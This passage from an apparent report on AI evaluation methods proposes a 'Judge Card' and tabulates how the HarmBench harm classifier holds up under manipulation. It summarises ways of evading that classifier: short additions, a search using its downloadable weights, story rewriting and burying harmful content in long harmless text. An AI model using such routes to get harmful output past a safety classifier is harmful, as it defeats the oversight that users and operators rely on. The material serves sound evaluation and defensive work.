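Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that lists several measures of how a judge responds to changes in its policy. It also gives a combined score from 0 to 1, but the separate measures are more informative because the combined score can mislead. GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model, flipped its verdicts no more often after rewording than on identical inputs, yet it scored 0.54, below GPT-5.4-mini's 0.70. Its score was low because 31 percent of its flips happened on clear-cut cases, and the formula penalises that share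 even when rewording adds no flips.

### A report card for one judge

No standard format exists for reporting a judge's robustness. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation in general as "only beginning to emerge." Gao recommends that papers on attacks report the judge's precision and recall on human-labelled outputs, a corrected success rate, and the flip rate (how often the judge's verdict changes) under at least one manipulation that leaves the correct label unchanged.

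The card below does this for the HarmBench classifier and adds the controls described above. Gao tested the classifier on different outputs than Eiras and colleagues did, so one study's rows are not directly comparable with the other's.

| Test | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clean outputs | F1 0.90; misses 2.6%; false alarms 16% | Gao: 596 outputs, about 270 harmful |
| Four short additions, at least one succeeds | Flip rate 3.4% (interval 2–6%); misses rise to 5.9% | Gao: about 263 true positives |
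| Search using the judge's weights | Flip rate 70% (interval 54–86%); misses would rise to about 71% | Gao: 30 confident true positives |
| Rewriting as a story | Misses rise from 12% to 36% | Eiras and colleagues: 50 harmful outputs |
| Very long harmless addition | Misses rise from 12% to 94% | Eiras and colleagues |
| Manipulation meant to cause false alarms | Not tested | |
| Verdict changes on identical inputs | Not reported | |
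| Labels after manipulation | All 80 sampled flips still harmful | Gao: flips from four judges combined |

The 71 percent figure assumes that the search would work as well on all the true positives as it did on the 30 confident ones. The label check is also weaker than it looks for this judge, because only about nine of its verdicts flipped under the four additions, so few of the 80 audited outputs can have come from it. The clean F1 is probably too high, as explained earlier.

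On this evidence, the classifier is a reasonable choice for scoring short outputs from attacks that don't target the judge, as long as people label a sample to correct for its false alarms. It would be a poor choice as the only safeguard on a public system, because anyone can download its weights and run the search. A user may also be able to evade it without the search, by getting the model to bury a harmful answer in a long harmless one. Reporting only an F1 of 0.90 would not have shown that the classifier suits the first use better than the second.
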